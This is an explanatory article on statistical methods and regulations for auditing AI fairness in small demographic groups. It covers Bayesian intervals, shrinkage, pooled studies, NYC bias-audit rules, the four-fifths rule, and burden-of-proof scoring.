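| Group | People | Wald interval for the gap, in points | Bayesian interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
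| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The first row shows why the switch is necessary. The model predicted a high income for about 20% of everyone else but for neither of the two girls. Because the girls' results are identical, the Wald estimate of their variation is zero, and the interval is only about one point wide. The bootstrap gives the same interval because every resample of the girls' results is the same. The Bayesian interval is 68 points wide, which much better reflects the uncertainty of an estimate based on two people.

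A flat prior is still an assumption, equivalent to adding two imaginary people to the group, one with a favourable prediction and one without. Neither of the two girls got a favourable prediction, but the prior raises their estimated rate to 25%, about 5 points above everyone else's. When Ferrara and colleagues based the prior on the training data instead, the top of the interval fell from 49 points to between 0 and 4. With 1,522 people, the prior made almost no difference.

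Over 20 random divisions of the census data, the method found 1,097 violations in total, while using the Wald test for nearly every group, however small, gave 1,159. The switching point made little difference, as every value tested from 10 to 1,000 gave between 1,096 and 1,098 violations. On the COMPAS data, an ordinary rule that flags any gap above 10 points gave different results for one small group across divisions, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result every time.

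The method avoids false alarms, but like any test it can't detect harm in a group that is too small. If a system refuses 90% of people overall, as a popular employer might, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to detect harm, even if the system refuses every one of them.

### Synthetic people and pooled studies

A developer can also train a program to generate artificial members of a small group and then test the system on them. Herlihy and colleagues list synthetic test data among the existing ways to get more from a small sample. The method works only if the generator has learned how members of the group differ from everyone else. A generator trained on recordings of 12 people who stammer may produce a thousand new recordings, but these probably won't include repeated whole words if none of the 12 people repeated them. The same problem arose in the coaching study that blended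 its artificial recordings from three non-White participants.

Pooling studies increases the number of real participants. If five hospitals each test the same robot on 12 wheelchair users, combining their results gives a sample of 60 and lowers the standard error from 8.7 points to 3.9. This assumes that all five studies measure the same thing. If the true rate varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, perhaps because their corridors differ, the standard error of the average rises to 4.5, and the average may not describe any of the hospitals well. Pooling also assumes that the available studies are a fair selection. If companies publish only their good results, pooling makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

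### What more people would add

The table compares the robot's 12 participants who stammer with a sample of 48. The first column of results covers ordinary groups, whose true rates vary around 90% as assumed above. The other two columns cover a group with a true rate of 60%.

| Method | Typical error, ordinary groups | Average estimate if the true rate is 60% | Typical error if the true rate is 60% |
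|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people, own result | 8.7 points | 60% | 14 points |
| 12 people, with shrinkage | 4.3 points | 82.5% | 23 points |
| 48 people, own result | 4.3 points | 60% | 7 points |
| 48 people, with shrinkage | 3.3 points | 73% | 13 points |

For ordinary groups, shrinkage improves the estimate as much as recruiting 36 more people, without collecting more data. For a group with a serious problem, shrinkage makes the estimate worse, while recruiting those people halves the error. Audits are done mainly to find such groups, so shrinkage is better suited to describing many groups overall than to making a decision about one of them.

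Adding participants is expensive. At about an hour per session, testing 36 more people would occupy a robot and a supervisor for roughly a working week. Finding them may take more work than testing them. If one person in 100 has a stammer, a company that picks people at random has to screen about 3,600 to find 36. It could find them faster through a support group, but the group's members may differ from other people who stammer. For many systems, someone must also determine the right answer in every case, which *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* gives as one reason audit data are scarce.

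More data about small groups also means more risk for their members. If an employer reports that a tool gave low scores to two of its three Black women over 60, their colleagues can probably work out who they are. Herlihy and colleagues warn that assigning people to categories such as race can endanger members of marginalised groups, particularly when someone infers the category instead of asking. An independent auditor can reduce the risk by keeping the personal details and giving the company only the results, but people should still be free to refuse. None of the statistical methods avoids this problem entirely, since they all require data on who belongs to the group.

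### Rules that let auditors leave groups out

Some official rules let auditors leave small groups out of comparisons. *The Rules of the City of New York* require employers that use automated hiring tools to have had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. But the auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city department responsible for the rules added this provision after public comments on an earlier draft (NYC DCWP, 2023). It was still in the published rules in November 2025.

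In the city's own worked example, the provision would let an auditor omit the only impact ratio below 0.8 among the 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity. That ratio, 0.789, is for Native American or Alaska Native women, who make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants (0.7%). The tool selects seven of them.

The small sample is a good reason to distrust this ratio. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. Its approximate 95% interval is 0.44 to 1.40. Even if the tool were equally likely to select these women and white men, the best-served group, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time by chance.

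But a percentage is the wrong way to decide which groups are too small. With 100,000 applicants, the provision lets an auditor omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough to measure. It doesn't let the auditor omit the ratio for a group of four in a sample of 168, because four is 2.4% of the sample, which is above the cutoff. The city's second example has two groups of that size. The tool gives high scores to three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and two of the four women, and that difference of one person lowers the impact ratio from 1.00 to 0.67. JD Supra advises readers to treat figures from such small samples with caution.

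The rules limit the damage from omitting a group's ratio by requiring the auditor to justify each omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so anyone can work out the missing ratio with one division. Auditors could do better by publishing every ratio with an interval, which would keep the group of 17 people in the results while showing how uncertain its ratio is.

The American four-fifths rule has a different exception. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. (This is a ratio, although Ferrara and colleagues treat it as a 20-point gap. Selection rates of 10% and 5% differ by only 5 points but have a ratio of 0.5.) Under Section 4D, a rate below this threshold may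 not count if the difference rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Investigators may then consider data from a longer period or from similar uses of the same method elsewhere. This is better than the 2% provision because it depends on the strength of the evidence and suggests where to find more, but the group still gets no protection if nobody looks for that evidence.

The US federal government may soon drop the guidelines. They are based on disparate impact, which makes an employer liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on the law, concluded that the guidelines depend on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination.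 OPM, which manages the federal workforce, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, planned to rescind parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC said this would not change how other agencies apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission had sent the White House a proposed rescission for review. The EEOC does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December.

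Employers would still have reason to count, because liability for disparate impact does not disappear with the guidelines (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026). Allen and Timko, in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, report that California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have recently written this liability into state law, and that some of them have formally adopted the guidelines.

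### Who should bear the uncertainty?

As the police camera test showed, a company benefits from having little data if the rules accept any gap that isn't statistically significant. The people in a small group then bear the consequences of the company's choice not to find out whether the gap is real.

Some fairness measures make this worse. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* criticises a measure by the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues that multiplies a group's gap by its share of the data. Suppose a system is right for 85% of people overall but for only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The 70-point gap counts as 0.7 points and passes a limit of 1 point. If the company collected enough data from the group to raise its share to 20%, the same gap would count as 14 points and fail. Under a 1-point limit, no gap can fail, however large, if the group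 makes up less than 1% of the data.

The paper proposes two scores to show how the burden of proof could work. Both start from a group's accuracy, m, and its number of people, n:

optimist's score = m + 1.64 × √[m(1 − m)/n]

pessimist's score = m − 1.64 × √[m(1 − m)/n]

The system's overall score is the score of its lowest-scoring group. Until the data show otherwise, the optimist assumes the system is good enough and the pessimist assumes it isn't. The table shows what happens if the robot's measured accuracy for people who stammer stays at 58% as the company tests more of them.

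| People tested | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 82% | 35% |
| 120 | 66% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 61% | 56% |

The robot performs equally badly in every row. Testing more people worsens a company's result under the optimist's score and improves it under the pessimist's score. The police camera software passed under a rule that works like the optimist's score.

The paper tested these incentives by training models on increasing shares of 18 benchmark datasets. Both scores, even the optimist's, tended to rise with more data because the models became more accurate. This suggests that a developer can gain under either score by collecting more training data. It doesn't show that a company would gain from testing a finished product on more people, and the formula implies that it usually wouldn't under the optimist's score.

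The pessimist's formula also has a loophole. If the robot understands three people out of three, m is 1, the square root is zero, and the score is 100%, so a company could stop collecting data after three people. A regulator that wants to reward data collection should instead use the exact lower limit, which is 37% for three successes out of three.

Critics usually object that the pessimist's approach is too demanding. Even if the robot never fails, showing that it understands at least 90% of a group requires testing 29 people. According to the paper, combining a few attributes, such as ethnicity, nationality and gender, could produce 2,592 groups in Europe. Testing 29 people from each would take about 75,000 people, and a single failure in any group would mean testing more. Meanwhile, everyone, including the groups the rule is meant to protect, would have to do without a robot that might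 be useful.

A reasonable compromise is to make whoever can most easily reduce the uncertainty, nearly always the company, show that the system performs adequately for the main groups it expects to serve. The company should have to show the same for any smaller group that there is a known reason to worry about, such as people who stammer for a speech system. For the remaining combinations, if failures are minor and easy to correct, it could publish a wide uncertainty interval at launch and keep collecting results. A police camera or a hiring tool should have to meet a stricter standard than a robot that sometimes asks people to repeat themselves.

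Both scores also measure whether every group gets good enough service, not whether the service is equal across groups. A robot that understands 99% of one group and 91% of another meets a 90% standard, so an audit still needs to report the gap.

### What a fairness study should report

- The number of people in each group and the number of trials per person, which expose studies that count one person's repeated trials as independent evidence.
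- The number of errors in each group, which exposes rates that depend on one or two mistakes.
- An interval for every gap and, for any claim of equal treatment, a margin fixed in advance. These expose tests that were too small to find a problem.
- How the researchers found their participants and who was missing, which exposes selection bias.
- How they decided who belonged to each group, which exposes gaps that labelling mistakes have hidden or created.
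- The lighting, equipment and other test conditions for each group, which expose confounders.
- Every group, measure, threshold and prompt they tried, and which of these they chose before seeing the results. This exposes selective reporting.
- The raw result beside any shrunken, synthetic or pooled estimate, which exposes harm that a model has averaged away.
- The size and results of every group left out of the main analysis, which expose rules that make small groups disappear.
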